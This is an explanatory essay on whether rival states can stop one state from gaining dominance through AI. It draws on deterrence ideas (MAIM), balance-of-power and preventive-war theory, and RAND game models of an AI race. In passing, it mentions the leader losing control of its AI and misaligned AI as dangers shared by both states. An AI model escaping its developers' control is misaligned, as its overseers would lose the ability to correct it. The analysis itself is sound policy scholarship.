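# Whether Rival States Can Prevent One State from Dominating Through AI

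## The claim that rival states put a ceiling on AI dominance

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to strengthen their economies and armed forces. The United States and China are the main competitors. If either pulled far enough ahead, its AI might give it power that no other country could resist, and the others have reason to worry about this before it happens. They could build up their own AI, form alliances, spread the technology to end the leader's monopoly, or threaten to disable the leader's projects. It is an open question whether they would try to stop the leader, and whether they would succeed.

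One view is that competition between states limits how dominant any one of them can become through AI, because rivals would intervene. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defends a version of this view. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, had suggested a government programme to build superhuman AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The paper replies that China would not "sit idle" while such a programme ran. It argues that the plan assumes rivals would accept a lasting imbalance, or even a risk of human extinction, without acting to prevent it. It predicts that they would instead resort to sabotage, and calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

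### Terms

The leader is the state with the most capable AI, and a rival is any state that fears falling behind it. The leader's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current AI capability. Some people in American policy debate treat this lead as a limit on how much the US can slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as US companies are ahead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Zilan Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer about how far ahead would be far enough. She also found that people count China's electricity, talent and data as signs that it is catching up, although she thinks none of these will matter much to frontier AI in the near term. They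 affect a lead measured in time only if they change how fast a rival can reach the leader's current capability.

Superintelligence, which remains hypothetical, means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which would take years if slow and weeks or months if fast. One reason to expect a fast takeoff is the prospect of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if the whole effort ran only ten times faster than today's, they point out, a decade of progress would take a year. A leader with a six-month lead could then do what would take five years at today's pace before its rival reached the leader's starting point. The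 same lead would matter much less if both sides worked at today's pace.

A state can lead in AI without dominating other states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists turning superior AI into a decisive advantage over other actors as a separate difficulty for a US national AI project. The standard term for such an advantage is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a superiority, in technology and anything else that matters, great enough for its holder to take control of the whole world. Bostrom had AI projects in mind, but the term can also apply to states. It describes an ability, so a state could have a decisive strategic advantage and choose not to use it.

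How much superiority a state needs to dominate others depends on their capabilities. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* says that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Dominating other states may also be much harder than threatening to destroy them, because a dominant state may need to be safe from any attack they could mount, now or later.

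AI dominance, or a unipolar outcome, means that one state holds so much power through AI that no other state or coalition can effectively oppose it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries but is still deterred by their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", which also overturns the nuclear balance. Only a strategic monopoly clearly amounts to AI dominance, because a country that can still threaten nuclear retaliation has at least one effective means of opposition.

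Compute is the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training at the frontier takes many thousands of advanced chips, so it is hard to hide and gives saboteurs a target. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to its inputs. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model. A spy can therefore steal a model by copying its weights, and a company can give one away by publishing them, which makes it an open-weight model. A developer that stores copies of the weights elsewhere also keeps its model if a data centre burns down.

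A preventive attack aims to stop a future shift in power, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack believed to be imminent. Wrecking a data centre to keep its owner from reaching superintelligence would normally be preventive, because the attacker acts on what it expects the owner to become able to do, whether or not the owner is planning an attack.

### Five premises

The ceiling claim sounds like a single observation about how states behave, but it rests on five separate premises.

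1. Rivals notice the threat: they learn that the leader's AI programme could end in dominance.
2. They judge the threat worth resisting, given what resistance would cost them.
3. They have the means to offset the leader's advantage or to disable the projects that produce it.
4. They can act in time, before the leader holds a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The leader cannot shield itself from what they do, or recover from it quickly.

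Together, the five premises imply that no state reaches AI dominance, but this conclusion does not follow if any one of them is false.

Rival states could fail to stop the leader in several ways. If the leader trains its best system in secret, rivals with the will and the skilled saboteurs to stop it may not know they need to act. Rivals that do know may choose not to act because the leader is an ally, because it has promised them a share of the benefits, or because they fear war more than subordination. A small country might be alarmed and determined but have no way to reach a data centre on another continent. A larger one might have a good plan that takes three years to carry out when the leader needs eight months. Even a rival that hits its target in time might fail because the leader has a second site and a copy of the weights.

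The fourth premise requires rivals to act before the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, a leader with that advantage could take control of the world if it chose, so resistance would come too late. Rivals therefore have to act while the outcome is still uncertain, based on their beliefs about a technology that even its developers may not understand well.

The third premise allows two kinds of response. Rivals can offset the lead by building their own AI, joining forces or spreading the technology, or they can disable the leader's projects. Either is enough for the third premise, but the response they choose must also satisfy the fourth and fifth. If a leader needs only five years to dominate, a rival that would take ten years to match it can't impose a ceiling that way. Nor can the rival impose one through sabotage, even if it is ready to act tomorrow, if the leader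 has buried its data centres out of reach. The meaning of the fifth premise also depends on the response, because a leader protects itself from sabotage with guards, hardened buildings and spare capacity, but from imitation by restricting chip sales and securing its model weights against theft.

Barnett and Scher describe a situation close to MAIM, which they call Threat of Sabotage. Their main worry is that it stays stable only while states can see into each other's AI projects and can sabotage them. They think both conditions probably hold now, because frontier training needs so many chips, but that this could change. They also point out that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from getting hold of the AI, but weak enough that rival governments can still watch the project and interfere with it. A leading state that improved its security for good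 reasons might therefore weaken the first, third and fifth premises at once.

A person can find each of the five premises likely and still be entitled to only modest confidence in the conclusion. If each premise had a 90 percent chance of being true, and the five were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 33 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and the premises are not independent. For instance, secrecy makes a threat harder to notice and also shortens the time left to respond, while a rival that resents the leader enough to resist will probably also spend more on the means. A proper calculation would multiply the probabilities of each premise given that the earlier ones hold, and the result could be higher or lower.

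Showing that a premise is false also would not show that some state will dominate, because the five premises concern only what rivals can do to prevent it. The leader might never turn its AI into power over others, or might gain a decisive strategic advantage and not use it. It might also lose control of the AI, in which case no state would dominate.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that rivals will prevent AI dominance may mean claims of very different strength.

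The absolute version of the claim is that rivals always prevent one state from dominating through AI. For this to be true, all five premises would have to hold for every leader, at every takeoff speed and on every attempt. That is a demanding condition, because a leader needs only one successful attempt to dominate.

The conditional version of the claim is that rivals prevent dominance only if takeoff is slow. It rests mainly on the fourth premise and partly on the first, since a fast takeoff leaves rivals less time to find out what is happening. Two people who agree about how states behave could still disagree about whether a ceiling exists, because one expects takeoff to last years and the other expects weeks.

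In the delay version of the claim, rivals can slow a leader without preventing its eventual dominance. The fifth premise fails in part here, because the leader rebuilds after the damage. How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. A leader that is six months ahead and loses nine months to sabotage falls three months behind, provided that its rival's own work continues undisturbed. A leader that is two years ahead would still be fifteen months ahead after the same attack. Repeated delays could add up to prevention, but only if the rival can keep causing them and the leader does not learn to block them.

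Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to the absolute version of the claim. They hold that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but they call it a "potentially stable" form of deterrence that states would have to take care to maintain. Barnett and Scher's view is closer to a claim about delay. In their scenario, the threat of sabotage keeps AI progress slow, and they leave open whether this can last.

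### The starting position in late 2026

The United States currently leads in AI, and by most measures China is about half a year behind. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the model's overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

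Test scores are more confusing. In early October 2026, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the best Chinese models only 3 percent behind their American rivals on the LiveBench tests, down from about 9 percent in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But at the end of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

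New releases in the weeks between explain some of the difference, and so does the choice of test. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions and found them almost level, at 91.4 and 92.9 percent. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 80.1. Tests on which every strong model does well make almost any lead look small, so the estimates in months are probably the better guide.

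The American advantage in compute is much larger. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters as of May 2025 and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly sixteen to one in late 2026, though the two figures may not count the same chips. Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", with the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea well behind both powers. If any rival can stop the United States on its own for now, it is almost certainly China.

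## When states balance against a leading power and when they do not

China, or any coalition of smaller powers, can offset the American lead only if it tries to. International relations scholars use the term balancing for states' efforts to offset the power of a stronger state. They disagree about how often states balance and how often it works. Their dispute bears on two premises of the ceiling claim, that rivals judge the threat worth resisting and that they have the means to resist it.

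### Why states might balance

Kenneth Waltz gave the standard account in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He starts from anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above states to protect them. Each state has to protect itself, and it can't be sure what a much stronger neighbour will do with its strength, so weaker states that want to survive try to close the gap. Waltz thought anarchy and a wish to survive were enough to produce this behaviour. A balance of power can form even if no state wants one, just as competition between firms can produce a market price that no firm intended.

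States can balance internally, by building up their own economic, technical or military strength, or externally, by forming alliances. They can instead bandwagon, which means siding with the stronger state. Waltz compared bandwagoning to a contest for the leadership of a political party, in which people rush to join the likely winner because losing does them little harm and winning brings rewards. But a state that helps another to victory may become the winner's next victim, so he expected secondary states to join the weaker side if they were free to choose. He wrote in 1988 that "in international politics, success leads to failure," a line that Schweller quotes in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994).

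For AI, balance-of-power theory predicts that rivals will try harder the further the leader pulls ahead, but not how soon they will succeed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, no coalition formed against the United States. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz (2000) maintained that a new balance would come but accepted that his theory could not predict when. This weakness is tolerable in a theory about centuries of history, but it matters much more for AI because the ceiling claim also requires rivals to act in time.

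Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), which draws mainly on Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. How threatening a state looks depends on its total resources, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. Waltz's theory has difficulty explaining why most other industrial countries sided with the United States during the Cold War, even though it was richer than the Soviet Union throughout. Walt's explanation is that the Soviet army was closer and these countries feared Soviet intentions more. He found bandwagoning uncommon, and expected it mostly from weak states that had no useful allies.

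Schweller objected to treating bandwagoning as surrender. States also join the stronger side for gain, as Italy did in June 1940 when it entered the war against France, which was already losing. An AI leader could offer its followers benefits such as access to its models and a share of the wealth those models produce.

States can also resist in a weaker way, through "soft balancing", which means using diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to delay a leading power and raise its costs without confronting it militarily. Robert Pape argued in 2005 that states were doing this to the United States. A typical example is Turkey's refusal in 2003 to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory, though the United States invaded anyway. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in the same year that ordinary motives, such as trade, regional security and domestic politics,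 explained the supposed cases at least as well. They have a point, since a theory that counts every diplomatic quarrel as balancing is very hard to refute. Soft balancing would also do little to an AI leader unless it deprived the leader of something it could not replace.

### What the historical record shows

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon's France and later Germany. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined whether the pattern holds elsewhere by comparing five centuries of great-power coalitions in the European system, where the leader was the strongest land power, and the global maritime system, where it was the strongest sea power. Coalitions against the leader were frequent in Europe but much less so in the maritime system. As sea power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power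 became fewer and smaller. The great powers also allied with it more often than against it.

In an earlier conference paper, Levy and Thompson (2007) reported that great powers systematically balanced against leading land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker ones.

Levy and Thompson explain why states balance against some leading powers and not others by comparing what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a border, occupy territory and depose a government. A navy mostly protects trade, and the leading sea power is usually also the richest state and can offer others markets and protection. They cite the writer Norman Angell, who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism", and answered that only militarism encroached on social and political freedom.

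These results are harder to apply to AI because the European balance depended partly on Britain, a rich outside power that was willing to organise it. Britain was the leading sea power for much of this period and led five coalitions against France between 1793 and 1815. The United States has since taken over Britain's role, so a coalition against an American AI leader would have to find another organiser.

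Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) extends the study of balancing beyond modern Europe, with eight case studies that together cover more than 2,000 years. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after the Spanish conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. In several cases, one state came to dominate: Assyria in the Middle East, Rome around the Mediterranean, the Maurya empire in India and Qin in China. In a companion article, Wohlforth and eight co-authors concluded that the evidence contradicts any theory that international systems tend towards balance.

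The most instructive case is Qin's conquest of its last six rivals in China between 230 and 221 BCE, more than a century after the reforms that had made it strong. Those rivals had generations to act. They formed alliances against Qin several times, but Qin broke these up with bribes, threats and separate deals. Their defeat suggests that a slow AI takeoff would not guarantee that other states could limit the leading state's power.

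We can't tell from eight cases how often balancing fails in general, and ancient states lacked modern intelligence services and nuclear weapons. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni challenged the article's conclusions in 2009, and Wohlforth and his co-authors replied in "The Comedy of Errors?". Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject that year, largely sided with the sceptics of balance-of-power theory. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he wrote that the evidence ruled out the stronger versions of the theory but perhaps not a weak one, which would keep Waltz's account of why states balance and drop his prediction that balances result.

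In *Balancing in Neorealism*, Parent and Rosato (2015) reached a conclusion more favorable to Waltz. They found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided balancing through alliances but consistently balanced internally, by arming and by imitating their rivals' military advances. A researcher who counts only alliances will therefore miss much of the balancing.

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Parent and Rosato studied what individual states did, Levy and Thompson studied which coalitions formed, and Kaufman and colleagues studied who won. States can try to balance in nearly every case and still fail in many. The ceiling claim holds only if they succeed, so the most relevant evidence is the record of outcomes, which is mixed.

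### When balancing costs too much

States sometimes hold back from balancing against a leading power because it is already too strong. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American predominance after the Cold War was durable and peaceful, though most scholars at the time expected it to be neither. He saw American withdrawal from international affairs as the main danger.

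*World Out of Balance* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2008) accepts the usual view that pressure on a leading state may grow with its power up to a point, but argues that beyond a certain concentration of power, the pressure falls as power grows. Balancing then takes so many resources, and is so unlikely to work, that other states stop attempting it. Stuenkel, in a *Book review* (2015), calls this a bold prediction, since many people in 2008 expected American hegemony to end soon.

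Simple arithmetic shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose that a leader faces five equally strong rivals, and that a coalition must be stronger than the leader to stop it. If the leader has 30 percent of the system's power, each rival has 14 percent, and any three together are stronger than the leader. At 40 percent, they need four. At 45 percent, each rival has 11 percent and they need all five, so the leader can defeat the coalition by bribing or frightening one member. Above 50 percent, even all five together are weaker than the leader.

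Real coalitions are weaker than their members' combined resources suggest. Allies disagree about who should pay and who should take the risks, and they can't direct those resources as one government can. Internal balancing has a different problem. Wohlforth emphasised that a state arming itself to challenge a distant leader alarms its neighbours first. If China builds up its strength, Japan and India have more reason to stay close to the United States.

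Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), argued that defenders of the threshold argument confuse the absence of a new balance of power with the absence of any attempt to create one. He pointed to "leash-slipping", in which states build up their own capabilities to depend less on the United States, even if they do not expect it to attack them. Middle powers' efforts to control their own AI chips, data centres and models, which Segal describes as AI sovereignty, look like a current example. Segal doubts these efforts can succeed if frontier AI keeps requiring so much energy, computing power and capital.

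According to a more recent reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, published by the Cato Institute, China already constrains the United States, and this balancing shows that the world is no longer unipolar. If so, American predominance lasted only a few decades. That is still longer than many forecasters predicted, and it could be far longer than an AI leader needs.

### When domestic politics gets in the way

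States may also fail to balance even when they have the means to. Schweller calls this underbalancing in *Unanswered Threats* (2004). A threatened state may fail to recognise the danger, decide not to react, or react in "paltry and imprudent ways". His 2006 book of the same name attributes underbalancing to four features of domestic politics. Leaders may disagree about whether there is a threat, or be too divided to act together. Society may be too fragmented to make sacrifices, or the government too insecure to demand them. He tested the theory on Britain and France between the world wars, on France from 1877 to 1913, and on the war of 1864 to 1870 in which Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay fought Paraguay.

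China does well on some of these measures. According to Segal, the Chinese Communist Party clearly controls the country's technology firms, sets long-term strategy and directs private effort towards the government's goals. The European Union, which needs agreement among 27 governments for many important decisions, looks much more likely than China to underbalance.

Even a disciplined government will find it harder to agree about the threat from AI than about a military build-up. In the 1930s, other governments could see that Germany was building tanks. A leader who worries about American superintelligence has to persuade colleagues that a hypothetical technology is possible and close, when many AI researchers disagree. States that would respond quickly to a military build-up could therefore underbalance against AI.

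### Whether an AI leader is more like a land power or a sea power

In most respects, an AI leader currently looks like a sea power. It sells useful products and services to other countries and does not need to occupy any of them. Private companies do most AI development, for commercial reasons. Segal reports that US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. The United States, the current AI leader, is also the leading naval power, so Levy and Thompson's findings apply to it directly.

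*Sea Power*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, models naval competition and tests the model on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It attributes the concentration of sea power to high fixed costs and heavy capital requirements, which frontier AI also has. The model also implies cycles and periods of intense arms competition. For example, when Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, the new battleship made existing fleets obsolete, including Britain's own, and gave Germany a chance to compete from a more equal start. A new method of building AI could give China a similar chance if it made the leader's existing chips or models less valuable.

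The comparison with sea power has a limit, however. Levy and Thompson's argument is about threats to a state's territory and constitution, and ships matter to it only because they are poorly suited to making such threats. Superintelligence might be well suited to making them, since Segal warns that whoever achieves it could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or design new weapons to seize power. A leading state that could do that to a foreign government would pose the kind of threat that once required an army. Distance made Britain and the United States less frightening, but it would offer little protection against this threat.

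So an AI leader could resemble a sea power for most of its rise and a land power only near the end. That would weaken the ceiling claim, because other states would buy from the leader and ally with it while resistance was easy, and would become frightened once it was difficult or impossible. Levy and Thompson's results for land powers also suggest that states would react late, since the great powers balanced against land powers close to hegemony but not against weaker ones. Balancing that late could still work when conquest took years of marching and fighting.

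China may not wait so long. It already regards the United States as a military rival, so on Walt's theory it has reason to treat American AI as threatening from the start. American behaviour also matters, because a government programme that openly aimed at supremacy would look more aggressive than the same research done by companies seeking customers. Japan, South Korea and the European countries rely on American protection and have less reason to fear the United States, so they will probably respond later than China, if they respond at all.

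### If the lead crosses the threshold before rivals react

An AI lead crosses Wohlforth's threshold only when it has produced economic and military superiority large enough to discourage resistance. Wohlforth based his case on an American lead in economic, military and technological strength together, along with a favourable location. Measured by compute alone, the United States has already crossed the threshold. It has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance on Segal's estimate, which is too much for any coalition to match with the chips that now exist. But China has an enormous manufacturing sector, a large army and nuclear weapons, and an American advantage in chips does not cancel these.

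Whether rivals can combine in time depends mainly on how quickly the leader's share of power grows. In the example with five rivals, a coalition could outweigh the leader until the leader's share reached 50 percent. If that share rose from 30 percent by one percentage point a year, the rivals would have twenty years to combine. If it rose by one point a week, they would have twenty weeks, less time than governments often need to negotiate a trade agreement. A rival that expected the leader to reach 50 percent might also consider attacking before then, which is the subject of preventive war theory.

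The threshold probably comes earlier than a decisive strategic advantage, because a leader crosses it as soon as resistance looks hopeless or too expensive to rivals. The United States was past the threshold in the 1990s by Wohlforth's reckoning, but it could not have conquered Russia or China. The threshold is therefore the effective deadline in the fourth premise for rivals that rely on balancing. Sabotage might remain possible for longer, because a state far too weak to match the leader might still damage its data centres.

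Crossing the threshold did not make American predominance permanent. China kept growing, largely by trading with the United States and its allies, until the claim that the world is unipolar became controversial again. Rivals of an AI leader might recover in the same way if the leader's technology spread and its progress slowed. But Segal points out that if advanced models can be used to build better ones, the gap between the AI powers and their followers could widen. The American lead of the 1990s had no comparable way to increase itself. If an AI lead does, the balance of power may not return for rivals that simply wait.

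### What each theory predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about how other states will behave as an AI lead grows.

| Theory | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power (Waltz) | Rivals try harder as the lead grows, however the leader behaves. | The lead grows for years, rivals know it, and they do no more than before. |
| Balance of threat (Walt) | Rivals respond to nearby, offensive or aggressive uses of AI more than to the size of the lead. | Rivals resist a restrained leader as strongly as an aggressive one. |
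| Threshold (Brooks and Wohlforth) | Balancing falls away once the leader is too strong for any likely coalition. | Rivals step up their efforts after the leader has become that strong. |
| Underbalancing (Schweller) | Divided states respond late or weakly, and united ones respond in time. | Divided states mobilise quickly, or united ones ignore a threat that their leaders acknowledge. |
| Land and sea power (Levy and Thompson) | Great powers side with a leader that seeks markets and combine against one that can seize territory or topple governments. | A large coalition forms against a leader that only sells AI. |
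| Internal balancing (Parent and Rosato) | Rivals copy the leader's AI and build their own before they form alliances. | Rivals pool their chips and models while neglecting their own programmes. |

China's drive to make its own AI chips is little help in choosing between these theories, because nearly all of them predict it. Inaction would be just as ambiguous. If Europe did nothing while the American lead doubled, Walt could say that Europeans did not feel threatened, Schweller that they could not agree, and Brooks and Wohlforth that they saw no point in trying. Later events would be more informative. A European build-up after a threatening American act would support Walt, while one after a change of government at home would support Schweller. If Europeans were frightened and united but still did nothing, the most likely explanation would be that the American lead had passed Brooks and Wohlforth's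 threshold.

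## Why a state that is falling behind might strike first

A rival that expects to become too weak to resist has a reason to fight while it still can. If rivals reason this way, they could attack the leading state well before its AI gives it power over anyone. But war harms both sides, and a leading state that fears an attack can offer concessions to avoid it. Scholars of preventive war therefore try to explain why the two sides would fail to reach a deal.

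### Why the leader's promises may not be enough

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational states ever fight, since war destroys some of what they could have divided between them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) illustrates the puzzle with a dispute over territory. Suppose one state would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would take all the territory, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. By fighting, the first state can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the territory's original value, and its opponent can expect 24%. If the opponent hands over 56% without a fight, it keeps 44%, and the first state does as well as it could expect to do in a war.

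Such a settlement can fail because states hide or exaggerate their strength, so each misjudges what the other will accept. It can also fail because one side doesn't trust the other to honor it. Nobody enforces agreements between states, and a state that makes a deal today may have good reasons to break it later. Scholars call this a commitment problem. Powell showed that it can cause war even between states that know everything about each other, if a large amount of power shifts between them quickly.

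A state that leads in AI would have a severe commitment problem. It could sincerely promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and leave other governments alone, but its rivals would know that nobody could punish it for breaking the promise once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that a state's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can have it. A Chinese government that trusted the current US president would still have to guess about the next one. The leading state may be able to make its promises more believable, but a public pledge alone probably wouldn't be enough.

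Better information would not always prevent war. Powell gives the example of Britain, which made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they understood his aims and decided they would rather fight than satisfy him. Similarly, a rival that learned exactly how close the leading state was to superintelligence might become more willing to attack.

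### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a rival must divide a benefit worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight today, each wins with probability 0.5, and the winner takes the whole benefit in every period. War today therefore gives the rival 5 on average, minus its losses from fighting.

If the rival waits, its chance of winning a war falls before the next period. The leader can try to prevent war now by giving the rival all of today's benefit, which is worth 1. After that, the leader need not offer more than the rival could get by fighting in the next period, which is 9 × (0.5 − the shift in power) minus the cost of war. If that amount is negative, the rival would not fight, and the leader can give it nothing. So waiting is worth at most 1 plus the larger of that amount and zero.

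| Cost of war | Shift in power | Value of war today | Highest value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 4.55 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 | Fight |
| 6 | Any | −1 | 1 | Wait |

In the second case, the two states could split the benefit equally for all ten periods. Each would get 5, more than it would get from war. But after the shift the leader would win a war with probability 0.9, so it could cut the rival's total for the last nine periods from the promised 4.5 to 0.4. The rival expects this, so it attacks before the shift.

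With these numbers, the rival fights if the shift is larger than one-eighteenth, or about 5.6 percentage points, and war costs less than 4. If war costs more than 4, no shift is large enough to make the rival fight. Nuclear retaliation could easily raise the cost above 4.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the rival's chance of winning fell by 0.05 in each of eight periods, the total drop would be 0.4, the same as in the second case. But with a war cost of 0.5, the rival would never attack, because the leader could concede enough in each period to make up for that period's loss. In a fast takeoff, the whole shift happens while the leader has little to offer in return.

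The example makes several assumptions that may not hold for AI. It assumes that both states know how large the shift will be and when it will come, and that the leader can't slow it down. It also assumes that the states care as much about a period ten years away as about the present, and that war would harm them as much after the shift as before it. Finally, it assumes that war would prevent the shift permanently. This is especially doubtful, because a leader that lost its data centres could build new ones unless the rival occupied the country or stayed strong enough to attack again. If war only postpones the shift, the rival gains less from it than the example suggests.

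The example also leaves out the cost of staying armed. Powell writes that a state may also go to war because it decides that deterring a threat year after year would cost more than trying to remove it. A rival that had to match the leader's spending on chips and electricity indefinitely might reach the same conclusion, even if it was keeping up.

### Hidden programmes

Power can shift because one economy grows faster than another, or because a government decides to build a weapon. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts are of the second kind. In their account, a rival that can see the government's decision can keep the peace by threatening to attack before the weapon is ready, which deters the government from starting. If the programme might be secret, however, the government may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals can react. Because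 rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

Even a weak suspicion that a large shift is coming could lead the rival to attack. In the worked example with a war cost of 0.5, war today is worth 4.5 to the rival. Waiting is worth at most 5 if no shift is coming and at most 1.4 if a shift of 0.4 is coming. The rival therefore does better by attacking once it thinks the chance of the large shift is above about 14 percent. In most cases where it attacked at that level of suspicion, no shift would have been coming.

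AI does not fit neatly into either of Debs and Monteiro's cases. Rivals can see large data centres, but they would have to guess whether one was for serving customers or training a more powerful model. They also may not see a new training method that makes the same chips far more productive. In the United States, companies do most of the building, so a threat against the government works only if the government is willing and able to restrain them.

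### Why sabotage is easier to choose than war

A rival may gain from sabotage even when it would lose too much from war. Suppose the rival would lose 6 units of benefit in a war, so it would never start one. The two states share 1 unit equally in each period until the leader's AI matures, and after that the leader takes everything. If the rival does nothing, it gets 0.5 today and nothing afterwards. If it can give up 0.1 to delay the leader's AI by one period, it gets 0.5 twice, minus 0.1, for a total of 0.9.

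Sabotage might start a war, which would leave the rival with −1 before subtracting what it spent on the sabotage. But the rival still does better by sabotaging the project than by doing nothing if the chance of starting a war is below 20 percent. So even if war would be very damaging, that does not protect a leader from every kind of attack.

However, each successful act of sabotage gains the rival only one period. To keep its share through all ten periods, the rival would have to succeed nine times. If each attempt had an 80 percent chance of working, and the attempts were independent, the chance of all nine succeeding would be about 13 percent. Sabotage could still be worthwhile if the rival used the extra time to catch up or negotiate, but on its own it better supports the claim that rivals can delay one state's dominance than the claim that they can prevent it.

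### Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Researchers have also built formal models of the AI race. Most of these models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Researchers disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does.

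In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared dangers such as misuse, loss of control of the AI, or war between great powers.

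Racing is the best choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while the other does not. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, this gain is 1.6. If c is 1, both countries race and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each by holding back. If c is 3, a country that expects the other to hold back will hold back too. But a country that expects the other to race will still race, because the other's acceleration already exposes both to the danger. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other.

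In this model, a government that thinks the winner will dominate the loser will set B very low, which widens the gap between winning and losing and makes racing more attractive. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries agree about the risks. If the countries disagreed, a single government that thought c was small could start a race, because the other would then do best by racing too, however dangerous it thought AGI was.

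Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Each round brings ordinary returns from AI. Cooperation becomes easier if the cautious pace brings better returns than racing, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, since the countries then expect many more rounds of those returns. With the numbers above and c at 1, suppose that both countries have committed to one pace until AGI arrives. If there is a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, restraint is stable as long as the cautious pace returns at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 0.6. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore find restraint hardest to maintain when they thought AGI was close.

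Neither country can attack the other in this model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, includes that possibility. Root starts with a single round between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds AI-designed "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

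Root's result on repetition looks surprising because repeated play often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating. That works only if the cheated player can still retaliate in the next round. An AI lead that grew from round to round, or a successful first strike, could remove this ability. This may be the most important difference between an AI race and the trade disputes or arms races in which states have learned to cooperate.

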